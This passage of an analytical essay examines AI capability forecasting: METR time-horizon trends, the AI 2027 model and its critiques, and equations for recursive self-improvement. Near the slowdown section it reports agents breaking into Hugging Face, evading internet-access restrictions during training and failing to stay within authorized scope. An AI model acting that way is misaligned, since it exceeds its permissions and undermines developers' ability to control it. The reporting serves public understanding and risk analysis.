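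They don't dispute the exponential growth. They also estimated each model's ability directly, as a number on an abstract scale, without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these abilities matched METR's published horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than the improved horizons they had calculated. METR's straight line may therefore describe growth in ability better than growth in task length.

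Dating a month-long horizon is difficult because nobody has measured the relationship between human time and AI difficulty beyond about 30 hours, the length of the longest tasks in the data. Suppose AI ability rises steadily, at a rate that lengthens the horizon tenfold a year where the relationship is straight. If the gap in difficulty between one-week and ten-week tasks is only a quarter of the usual gap for a tenfold increase in length, the horizon will go from one week to ten in three months, although AI ability is rising no faster. If the gap is four times the usual size, it will take four years.

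### Models that outgrow the tasks

When a model solves many of METR's hardest tasks, there are too few failures to show at what task length its success rate drops to 50%. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a 95% interval of about 5 to 61 hours. Extrapolating from the low end of that interval instead of the high end delays any forecast date by about ten months if the doubling time is 89 days, and by about 15 months if it is 131 days.

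That estimate still suggested that progress had accelerated, since it was double the value for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released two months before. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, thought the acceleration might be real or a statistical artefact. He quoted METR's David Rein, who wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The 80% horizon, which is easier to measure because the suite has many more short tasks, supports his caution. It rose only from 66 minutes for GPT-5.2 to 70 for Opus 4.6.

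By May 2026 the problem had worsened. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with those tasks, so METR gave only a lower bound for Mythos Preview. In June, METR published figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but did not consider them robust. From then until November, the best-known series in AI forecasting had no usable new data point for frontier models.

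Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on 20 November. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) explains that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. On tasks with automatically checkable answers, time horizons still grew exponentially. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's September release, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months.

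These figures allow a test of the three doubling times. Starting from 4.9 hours for Opus 4.5, a doubling time of 196 days gives about 13 hours for September 2026, 131 days gives 22, and 89 days gives 44. Astra's reported horizon of a working week is about 40 hours, so the 89-day doubling time, which was fitted only to data since 2024, came closest. The test is crude, because METR changed the tasks in between and the figure for Astra is second-hand. It still counts against the sigmoid's plateau, and the slowdown expected in *METR Time Horizons* hadn't clearly begun. If horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months from Astra's level, they would reach 167 hours around April 2027.

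### What forecasters expected

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) checked a forecast she had made that January, before she knew how Opus 4.6 would perform. The trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a 50% horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026. She raised this to 24 hours because growth might have sped up, and put her 20th and 80th percentiles at 15 and 40 hours. By early March, METR had already measured a horizon of 12 hours, and she considered her forecast much too conservative.

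Astra's working week is at about the 80th percentile of her forecast, and the year isn't over yet. A well-calibrated forecaster should see one result in five above that level, so the miss isn't serious, but it does show that raising an old trend by a fifth wasn't enough.

A forecast for a related measure did much worse. Researchers had estimated horizons for models that must answer without first writing out their reasoning. Using data from 2019 to April 2026, they predicted that this horizon could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra at about 15 to 40 minutes. Within months, it had probably passed the level forecast for 2028, and perhaps the one for 2030. This estimate also rests on too few tasks that Astra failed, so even its wider range, from 8 minutes to an hour, is rough.

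The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and superforecasters, concluded in 2026 that recent test results suggested the median expert was also substantially underestimating progress. Extending the recent trend would have produced better forecasts over this short period. But progress didn't slow during that period, so we can't tell from it whether experts or forecasters extending the trend would have recognized a slowdown sooner.

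### An acceleration found afterwards

The research group Epoch AI avoids the shortage of hard tasks by combining many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It estimates the difficulty of each test and the ability of each model together, so it can compare models that took different tests. But Nguyen and Fithian point out that this approach produces units with no outside meaning, so an index score of 150 doesn't correspond to any length of task.

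Epoch found that the best score on the index had grown about 90% faster since April 2024 than before, at roughly 15 points a year instead of 8. Its analysis used data up to December 2025, about 20 months after the change. Someone extending the earlier pace from GPT-4's score of about 126 in March 2023 would have predicted 153 for September 2026, but Astra scored 167, a difference of almost a year's growth at the new pace. That forecaster could have dismissed the first few high scores as noise.

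The same argument is now going on about 2026. On Epoch's index, the best public models have improved at about the same pace as in the previous two years. But METR, which used a similar index and included Anthropic's unreleased models, reported on 5 November that the company's progress since October 2025 had been about twice as fast as before. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, which then redacted the most important evidence.

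*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement) gives METR's range for the speed-up as about 1.3 to 3 times. It says that data from the public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos with no change in pace afterwards, but that data from the unreleased models rule this out. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph without trend lines, using only public models and only the largest one available at each time. dprkay thinks a jump at Mythos followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before fits the data quite well.

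A jump and a steeper line give nearly the same score for today but very different forecasts. Suppose an index had been rising by 15 points a year and is now 8 points above its old line. In two years, it will still be 8 points above that line if the cause was a single jump, but 38 points above if the pace has doubled.

### Research tasks inside OpenAI

Even a correct curve for METR's tasks might not describe ordinary work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the tasks are scored automatically, require no cooperation with other people or AI systems, and rarely punish mistakes. He also criticizes METR for timing a small, biased sample of people. If those people took twice as long as typical professionals, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would stay the same and a forecast date would move by one doubling time, or three to six months. Unrealistic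 tasks are a bigger problem, because progress on them may be faster than progress on real work.

METR's November update supports this concern. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful, and that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train models by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, but this is much harder when success is slow to confirm or difficult to define.

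OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives estimates from the company's own research. Between March and October 2026, the share of tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for work that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for four to eight hours. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

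Fitting curves like METR's to these figures, with each group of tasks placed at its midpoint on a logarithmic scale, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. The doubling time is about five months, similar to METR's, but the October horizon is only about a twentieth of a working week. The 80% horizon on the same curves hardly grows, from about 13 minutes to 16. These 80% values are unreliable because they lie far below the shortest tasks in the figures, but they agree with *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), which finds that OpenAI's real 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted.

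OpenAI's figures may understate progress because researchers choose what to give their agents, whereas METR gives every model the same tasks. As agents improve, people may hand them harder or vaguer work of the same length, which would lower the success rate. To separate that effect from a real limit on what agents can do, OpenAI would have to give its October agents the tasks from March.

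## The AI 2027 forecast

METR's chart tracks the length of tasks AI can complete, but a company that wants to automate its programmers also needs AI that is fast, cheap and able to work from vague instructions. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is the best-known attempt to use the chart to predict when such a system will arrive. Daniel Kokotajlo, the forecaster Eli Lifland, Scott Alexander and others wrote it as a month-by-month story. In it, AI takes over coding early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of the year. The dates rest partly on a statistical model that combines METR's trend with the forecasters' own guesses.

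The year in the title of *AI 2027* is earlier than the forecasters' median estimates. In *Timelines Forecast* (2025), after allowing for influences outside the model, Lifland put the median date for AI that can take over coding at 2030 and Jurkovic put it at 2028. Three forecasters from the company FutureSearch put it at 2033. But 2027 was among the most likely single years in the model's results, and the story follows that faster path.

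### From fifteen minutes to ten years

AI 2027 forecasts the arrival of a "superhuman coder". With 5% of its computing power, an AI company could run 30 times as many copies of this system as it has research engineers, and each copy would do coding tasks 30 times as fast as the best engineer. The system has to carry out experiments but doesn't have to decide which ones are worth running.

The simpler of the model's two methods extends METR's trend from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes in March 2025. Lifland and Jurkovic set the doubling time at 4.5 months, mainly as a compromise between METR's seven months for 2019–2025 and 3.5 months for the data since 2024. Jurkovic put the horizon a superhuman coder would need at six weeks of work, and Lifland put it at ten years. Lifland thought AI that could do six-month projects in a real job would be enough, but he multiplied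 this by 20 because METR's tasks leave out many difficulties of real work and its human testers weren't the best engineers. His 80% range for the required horizon ran from one month to 1,200 years.

The shape of the curve was also a matter of judgement. Lifland gave a 45% chance to exponential growth, 45% to superexponential growth in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and 10% to growth that slows down. The table shows how long exponential and superexponential growth would each take to reach different horizons, starting from March 2025 and ignoring the rest of the model.

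| Horizon required | Doublings | Exponential | Superexponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 9.9 | 45 months | 29 months |
| Ten years | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 1,200 years | 23.2 | 104 months | 41 months |
| Infinite | no limit | never | 45 months |

The superexponential doublings take 4.5 months, 4.05, 3.65 and so on, for a total of 4.5/0.1 = 45 months. This curve therefore reaches infinity at the end of 2028, whatever horizon the forecaster requires. Raising the required horizon from ten years to 1,200 years delays the exponential curve's forecast date by more than two and a half years, but the superexponential curve's by only four months.

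The full model repeats this calculation thousands of times, drawing new values for most of the uncertain numbers each time. It adds about four months for making the coder fast and cheap enough, and subtracts about one month because companies have better models in-house than they have released. It also assumes that progress speeds up as AI begins to help with research, so even the runs that start as exponentials become faster than exponential. Lifland's median was August 2027, with an 80% range from October 2025 to 2039.

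### Months for each missing skill

Lifland put more weight on a method that starts from the date when AI matches the best people on RE-Bench, METR's set of machine learning research problems. It then adds the time AI would need to gain each skill it still lacks, at the pace of progress in 2024. The table gives the forecasters' median estimates in months.

| Gap to cross | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
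|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take people about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large and complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without tests or detailed instructions | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Speed and cost | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything overlooked | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

The columns add up to about 43, 33 and 75 months. Medians of uncertain quantities don't add exactly, however, and AI's help with research would shorten the wait. With this method, Lifland's median was December 2028, Jurkovic's was 2027 and FutureSearch's was 2032.

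Splitting the forecast up like this shows where people disagree. FutureSearch allowed three times as long as Lifland for working without tests. Its forecasters noted that AI agents on RE-Bench had checked their scores about ten times as often as human experts, which the agents couldn't do on a project with no scoring program. But most of the numbers are guesses. Lifland got his 80% range for this gap, 0.8 to 45 months, by multiplying three other guesses. Lifland and Jurkovic acknowledged that no existing benchmark could test such estimates.

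### Starting from 15 nanoseconds

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a critique of the forecast, aimed mainly at its superexponential curve. He described a test by a Reddit user, who changed the starting horizon in the model's code from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. An AI with that horizon could do essentially nothing, yet the model's median date moved only to 2035, and its most likely date was still mid-2026.

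Starting from 15 nanoseconds adds 36 doublings. These add more than 13 years on an exponential curve, but only eight months on the superexponential curve with a ten-year target, because all of that curve's doublings have to fit into 45 months.

Lifland argues that the curve shouldn't be applied to such a weak system, because the case for superexponential growth is stronger at long horizons. That is a fair reply to the objection about nanoseconds. But superexponential growth also means that the date hardly depends on whether a superhuman coder needs a horizon of ten years or 1,200 years, both of which Lifland considered plausible.

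titotal also found little support for this particular curve. Lifland and Jurkovic had pointed to METR's faster doubling since 2024, which might be a temporary effect of new training methods. They had also argued that, for people, going from one-month to two-month tasks seems a smaller step than going from one day to two. This is a reason to expect some acceleration, but it doesn't favour 10% per doubling over 5% or 20%, and the original model treated the 10% as certain. They later withdrew another argument, that companies were releasing models sooner after training them, because it pointed towards slower growth, if anything.

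In a later exchange, titotal calculated that near the end of the curve, with median settings, AI would take about five weeks to advance from tasks that take 1,000 working years to tasks that take 10,000. The model counts AI's help with research separately, so human-led development would have to produce this advance, even though neither computing power nor training data changes much in five weeks.

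Lifland defends the superexponential curve in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. He argues that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon on METR's measure, which exponential growth could never reach with finite computing power and research. He also argues that very long tasks have more skills in common than short ones do, so an AI that masters some of them should quickly master others. He now thinks he should have given superexponential growth a probability above 45%.

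In April 2025 Lifland and Jurkovic had themselves doubted that horizons would ever become infinite, because METR counts an AI's failures even on tasks where people would fail too, and people fail more often as tasks get longer. Even if the argument from infinity is right, it doesn't establish when the acceleration begins or how strong it is, and the forecast date depends on both.

### A bug worth nine months

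titotal also ran the model backwards to compare it with the past, which its authors hadn't done before publishing it. With median settings, it implied that AI research in 2022 had moved at about 0.6 times its 2024 pace. Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools made algorithmic progress only 3% to 30% faster, so the lack of good tools in 2022 couldn't explain such a slow pace.

The cause was a mistake in the code. The model expresses the speed of algorithmic progress as a multiple of what people would achieve without AI. Suppose this multiple is 1.1 now and will be 8.5 when a superhuman coder arrives. The code made the whole multiple grow exponentially, which gives 3.06 at the halfway point. Lifland and Jurkovic had meant only AI's contribution, the part above 1, to grow exponentially. That part would rise from 0.1 to 7.5, which gives a multiple of 1.87 at the halfway point. The mistake also made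 the multiple fall towards zero in the past, when it should have approached 1.

Fixing the bug moved the median about nine months later. It also made the superexponential curve fit METR's past data much better and the exponential curve fit it worse. The reply to titotal admits that the better fit was luck.

Lifland had already made larger changes after suggestions from another critic, Peter Johnson, the most important of which took better account of diminishing returns to research. These changes moved his median from August 2027 to February 2029, and the bug fix moved it to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. A 30% chance is still worth taking seriously, but the median moved 27 months after outside readers checked the model, so the model isn't precise enough to date the event to within a year.

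titotal also found problems with the presentation. Lifland and Jurkovic had fitted a sigmoid to RE-Bench scores, but the simulation drew its dates from ranges the forecasters had set by judgement. Lifland said the fit had informed those ranges. Members of the team had also shared a chart as AI 2027's prediction, although the model hadn't produced it. *The Practical Value of Flawed Models*, a third party's reply to titotal, praises his investigation of these faults but finds him too confident in his philosophical conclusions.

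### Six stories for the same points

titotal's broadest objection was that many different curves fit METR's data reasonably well. He drew six of them, without endorsing any, and read off when each would reach the horizons that Jurkovic and Lifland had required.

| Curve | Six-week horizon | Ten-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's superexponential, with AI helping research | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
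| Exponential at the 2024–2025 pace | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Gentle acceleration, fitted to all the data | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run exponential | 2031 | 2035 |
| Sigmoid with a ceiling of ten hours | never | never |

The two fastest curves have already proved too fast, since GPT-6 Astra reportedly managed only tasks about a working week long, and at 50% reliability. The exponential at the recent pace has been the most accurate so far, but choosing it in 2025 would have meant assuming that a year or so of fast progress would continue.

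The AI 2027 forecasters liked this part of the critique and said it would have suited their own blog, but they disagreed with titotal about what follows from it. titotal wrote that nobody should base life decisions on such models and recommended plans that would still work if AI developed in unexpected ways. The forecasters replied that people can't avoid relying on some estimate. Someone deciding whether to go to law school has to consider how soon AI might make the degree worthless, and refusing to think about it amounts to assuming that AI is far away. This is a good argument for making a rough estimate, but a much weaker one for trusting the details of a particular curve.

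### Sixty-five per cent of the predicted pace

The story included many numerical predictions for 2025, so its authors could check its pace before 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that progress on these measures was about 65% of the predicted pace. In July 2026 they raised the figure to about 75% as more data came in.

In the scenario, the step from automated coding to superintelligence takes all of 2027, beginning 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, those 21 months become 32, so the step begins in late 2027 and ends in mid-2029. At 75%, it begins in August 2027 and ends in December 2028.

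The average hid large differences between predictions. In the original grading, AI companies' revenue was about 80% of the prediction, though it later exceeded that level and overtook the prediction. AI's boost to programmers' speed was only 17% of the prediction, by the forecasters' own estimate. This boost matters more than revenue for dating an intelligence explosion, because in the scenario AI speeds up its own development.

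By then the group had replaced the 2025 model. The AI Futures Model, released in December 2025, forecasts a somewhat weaker milestone, the "automated coder". This milestone arrives when the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model estimates how much effective compute an automated coder would take and when developers will have it, instead of extending the horizon by date.

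In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028. He shortened his doubling time from 5.5 months to four because of METR's new data. He also cut the 80% horizon he required from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, that judgement alone makes his forecast about six months earlier.

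In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that forecasting from time horizons had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knew what horizon an automated coder would need, or even whether any finite horizon would be enough. They now preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers.

Kokotajlo estimated the present uplift at 2, so AI's contribution, the uplift minus 1, was 1. He assumed that this contribution doubles every five months and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. Growing from 1 to 19 takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the automated coder in May 2028. If the present uplift is only 1.04, which he considers roughly the lowest plausible value, the date moves to spring 2030. A METR study had found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low, while Anthropic's employees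 reported an average of 4.

Forecasts based on time horizons, uplift and company revenue gave similar dates, which the authors found somewhat encouraging. But the agreement is weaker evidence than it might seem, because all three measures rise as the same models improve and the authors chose the thresholds themselves. Their overall forecasts for an automated coder still differed considerably.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | Median | 90% chance by |
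|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

In the same update, they estimated that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the story's pace.

### A result the model had given less than 4%

These forecasts held for less than three months. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that the company's progress had roughly doubled in pace. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused this, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

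Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred that AI was making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. That put the company five months ahead of the AI 2027 story. In August, even Kokotajlo's distribution, the most aggressive of the three, had implied less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

All the authors now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027. A company with this system would rather dismiss all its human researchers than do without AI. The system is harder to build than an automated coder. In August, Kokotajlo gave it only an even chance of arriving before 2029.

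To get a new date, they kept only the simulated histories in which AI's effect reached 1.7 by November 2026. The median date among these was February 2027. Also requiring an effect of 1.2 in May gave later dates, and simple extrapolations without the full model gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The February date deserves the least weight because it comes from simulated histories that they had considered very unlikely.

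The estimate of 1.7 is also hard to check because of Anthropic's redactions. If AI caused half of the acceleration instead of 80%, its effect would be about 1.45. The AI blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He thinks shorter forecasts are justified but worries that some people are now overreacting.

### Progress as fast as technically feasible

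The authors' dates all depend on assumptions about slowdowns. The 2025 model assumed that neither governments nor AI companies would slow development. The August 2026 medians assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, and the November forecast assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown". FutureSearch did allow for slowdowns in its overall forecast. *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* explains that its forecasters moved their median from 2032 to 2033 mainly because governments might intervene, or AI companies might stumble or have other priorities.

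Companies did slow some of their work in 2026. On 18 August, two days after the August medians came out, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. Its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. It also held back its largest planned training run of this kind until 28 August. Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on internet access during training, and the company said it would pause all other training of its most capable models and any use of them with tools. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests.

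A curve fitted to earlier models can't predict decisions like these, but the pauses so far have been too short to change the forecasts much. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a complete two-week halt leaves them about 8% shorter than they would have been, a difference that METR's chart could not show. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by late November, as Zvi noted in *AI #196*. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, according to The Indian Express, so its pause didn't stop its main training runs.

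Withholding a model from release can also distort the data. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that companies' internal models were about 1.2 months ahead of their public ones. If a company withholds its best models for longer, a curve drawn through public models will flatten even though research has not slowed.

A one-year halt would have a larger effect than the bug titotal found. Forecasters can't allow for this by adding a fixed delay, because the chance of a halt depends partly on the trend itself. OpenAI's pauses followed incidents in which capable agents escaped their restrictions, so faster progress may make a long pause more likely. Public support for a slowdown is weak evidence that one will happen. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) points out that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down while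 METR was documenting his company's acceleration.

The forecasters hope the condition on their forecast will not be met, as von Foerster and his co-authors did in 1960. Their November update calls for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. If there is a long pause and no superhuman AI researcher appears in 2027, their forecast will be neither right nor wrong. A shorter pause would leave the result open to dispute, so anyone who plans to score the forecast should decide now how much slowing counts as "substantial".

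## The equation for AI that speeds up its own development

A curve fitted to past progress can't show an acceleration that hasn't started yet. The AI 2027 simulation was meant to account for AI's help with research, but its dates still depended heavily on METR's trend. Other researchers start with an equation for how research effort turns into progress, assume AI supplies the effort, and calculate how fast AI would then improve.

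### From Jones's research function to a blow-up

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed this equation for technology in general:

A′ = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β).

A is the level of technology, A′ is the speed at which it improves, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. λ (lambda) sets how much extra researchers speed up progress, and β (beta) sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, δL^λ/A^β. This rate falls as technology advances, so growth keeps slowing unless the number of researchers increases. As GovAI notes, computer hardware, agriculture and drug development have all needed many more researchers to keep improving at the same pace.

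The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains how Davidson and three co-authors adapted the equation to AI. Suppose AI can do all AI research as well as people can, and the supply of computing power, C, is fixed. Let A measure the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research it does per unit of computing. The total research labour is then L = CA, because software that is twice as efficient does twice as much research on the same chips. Replacing L with CA gives

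A′ = δC^λ × A^(1+λ−β).

Since δC^λ is constant, this is the equation Sandberg discusses, X′ = gX^φ, with φ = 1 + λ − β. Efficiency therefore reaches infinity at a finite date whenever λ is greater than β. Researchers usually state this condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β is the returns ratio. If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential, and if r is below 1, growth slows even though machines do all the work. The feedback loop is the same as in Kremer's population model, with copies of AI systems in place of people.

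Good wrote that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that diminishing returns could prevent one.

*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives GovAI's central estimates as λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, a ratio of 1.386. When efficiency doubles, the extra labour makes research 2^1.40 = 2.64 times as fast, while harder ideas divide its speed by 2^1.01 = 2.01. The net gain is a factor of 1.31, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. GovAI starts from a first doubling of 4.5 months, so infinitely many doublings would take 4.5/(1 − 0.763), or 19 months. After nine doublings, about 17 months in, AI would be improving more than ten times as fast as at the start, and a year of progress at the original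 pace would take about five weeks. GovAI treats the infinity at the end as the point where the model breaks down, not as a prediction.

Ord also uses the letter r, but for the exponent 1 + λ − β instead of the ratio λ/β. The two are easy to confuse because they are almost identical with GovAI's estimates, at 1.39 and 1.386. But with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.3, the ratio is 2 and Ord's r is only 1.3. Both are above 1 whenever λ is greater than β, so mixing them up doesn't change whether growth blows up, but it can badly distort the date.

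The 19 months begin when AI has taken over all the research. The equation doesn't give a date for that, so anyone who wants a calendar date still has to estimate the starting point from a trend. GovAI mentions tentative extrapolations in which AI automates months-long research projects by mid-2028.

### Estimating the returns ratio

Researchers can estimate the ratio λ/β from past growth. When progress is steady, δL^λ/A^β stays constant, so λ times the growth rate of research effort equals β times the growth rate of efficiency. The ratio is therefore the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. GovAI relies mainly on Ho and Whitfill (2025), whose central estimates from historical data on AI progress range from 1.2 to 1.9 across three areas of AI research.

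A rough calculation shows how much the answer depends on the data. Suppose a third of research spending goes on staff, whose numbers grow 2.5-fold a year, and the rest on computing power, which grows 3.3-fold a year. These figures are consistent with the estimates Cunningham and colleagues collected, and imply that research effort grows about threefold a year. The table combines that growth with different published estimates of algorithmic progress.

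| Yearly gain in efficiency | Returns ratio |
|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (initial training, small models) | 0.4 |
| 2.5-fold (initial training, frontier models) | 0.8 |
| 3-fold (initial training, 2024 estimate) | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold (all of development, 2025 estimate) | 1.1 |
| 10-fold (all of development, 2026 estimate) | 2.1 |

The ratio can be above or below 1, depending on whose measurement is used. The calculation also leaves out the computing power companies use to run AI researchers, because no data on it are available. GovAI's notes cite an estimate with a similarly wide 90% interval for the ratio, from 0.727 to 2.094.

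The central value of λ, 1.40, is also surprising. In Jones's model λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of research. If λ were 1 and β stayed at 1.01, growth would not blow up. If λ were 1 and β fell enough to keep the ratio at 1.386, the blow-up would come after about 26 months instead of 19. The date depends on both exponents, but only their ratio can be estimated from growth rates alone.

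The equation also assumes that a large enough number of weak researchers can replace a strong one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that, on this assumption, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led OpenAI's early work on GPT models. It proposes a model that separates the share of research tasks AI can do from the amount of work it does per unit of computing. Ord agrees that the standard equation describes an explosion of labour, not of intelligence, but he regards it as something of a lower bound because AI could also do research on making itself smarter. The objection about weak researchers matters most before full automation, when a company might have millions of copies of an AI that still can't do the hardest parts of the research.

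Experiments are another potential bottleneck. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and in the equation its supply is fixed. GovAI reports that, on the limited data available, software alone can't cause an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody knows whether they have to. Researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small experiments, but these may miss what matters in a frontier model.

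If the supply of computing power isn't fixed, better AI can also speed up its own development by earning money to buy more chips or by designing better ones. Davidson and his co-authors put these effects into a matrix, and Cunningham and colleagues explain the resulting condition. Each entry gives the percentage by which one input's growth speeds up when another input rises by 1%. Acceleration sustains itself if the matrix's dominant eigenvalue, a single number for the combined strength of the loops, is above 1. For example, suppose a 1% rise in software speeds up software progress by 0.9% and hardware progress by 0.3%, while a 1% rise in hardware speeds up hardware progress by 0.7% and software progress by 0.3%. Neither loop would sustain acceleration alone, but together they would, because the dominant eigenvalue is about 1.12. The hardware loop is slower, since building factories takes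 years.

### Superexponential growth without a blow-up date

Even with strong returns, growth may never blow up. Ord replaces the power of A with any function, A′ = f(A). A small rise dA takes a time of dA/f(A), so the time needed to climb from the starting level A₀ to infinity is

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to infinity.

Growth has a blow-up date only if this integral is finite. It is finite for the hyperbola, where f(A) = A², and infinite for the exponential, where f(A) = A. It is also infinite for a function between these, f(A) = A × log A, even though growth then eventually overtakes every exponential. The value of A is squared in each fixed interval, going from 10 to 100 to 10,000 to 100 million, but remains finite on every date.

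Few functions fall into this gap, and Ord would have considered it a minor point if progress were continuous. But AI improves in cycles, because researchers have to design, train and test a system before it can help with the next one. If each cycle takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number fit before any given date. Each cycle adds a finite amount, so there is no blow-up, however large the gains.

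Ord proves that a blow-up requires cycles to shrink so fast that infinitely many fit into a finite time. The gains per cycle hardly matter, as long as their total grows without limit. Cycles of a month, half a month, a third of a month and so on don't shrink fast enough, so there is no blow-up even if capability multiplies by a larger factor each time. If each cycle instead takes half as long as the one before, adding one unit of capability per cycle is enough.

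Falling doubling times therefore don't establish that a blow-up is coming. Even if every cycle takes three months, the doubling time can shrink towards zero if the gains from each cycle keep growing. Ord suggests that AI companies report their cycle times, which outsiders can't work out from a chart of capability.

Some training runs now take three months or more, according to GovAI. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that this need not stop the acceleration. Better algorithms have already made training runs and experiments more efficient, so both could keep getting faster. Companies can also keep improving a model after its initial training without starting again. Ord accepts that cycles could become much shorter but thinks they are very unlikely to shrink to zero. He seems right, since even a very efficient experiment takes some time.

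He expects growth to speed up while AI shortens the cycles, then settle into a much faster exponential, and finally level off at some ceiling. A hyperbola fitted during the first phase might match the data very well and still give a blow-up date that would never arrive. The faster exponential could still be dangerous. If AI made research ten times as fast, companies would make a decade of progress in a year, even without a blow-up.

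Li and colleagues reach a similar result by adding a fixed delay between finding an improvement and putting it to use. In their version of the equation, any delay removes the blow-up, whatever the returns ratio. With a delay of three months and a ratio of 1.386, the number of doublings eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. At that rate, software would go from a thousand times better than at the start to about a million times better in about half a year.

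A measure of a system's performance can also become infinite while the system itself remains limited. Ord gives the example of the average time a system works before making a mistake, which becomes infinite when its reliability reaches 100%. Such a system could still be slow, expensive or unable to learn anything new. METR's time horizon is a somewhat similar measure. An AI could have an infinite horizon on METR's kind of tasks and still lack abilities that the tasks don't test.

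### The date if the equation were true

Li and colleagues also asked how well anyone could predict the blow-up if the simple equation, with no delay, were exactly right. They treat 4.5 months as the doubling time at the initial growth rate, which starts rising immediately, so the first doubling takes 3.9 months and the blow-up comes after 16.65 months instead of 19. The time to blow-up is 1/((λ − β) × g), where g is the initial growth rate, about 15.4% a month. The next table keeps β at 1.01 and changes only the returns ratio.

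| Returns ratio | Time to blow-up |
|---|---|
| 1 or less | never |
| 1.01 | 54 years |
| 1.1 | 5.4 years |
| 1.2 | 2.7 years |
| 1.386 | 16.65 months |
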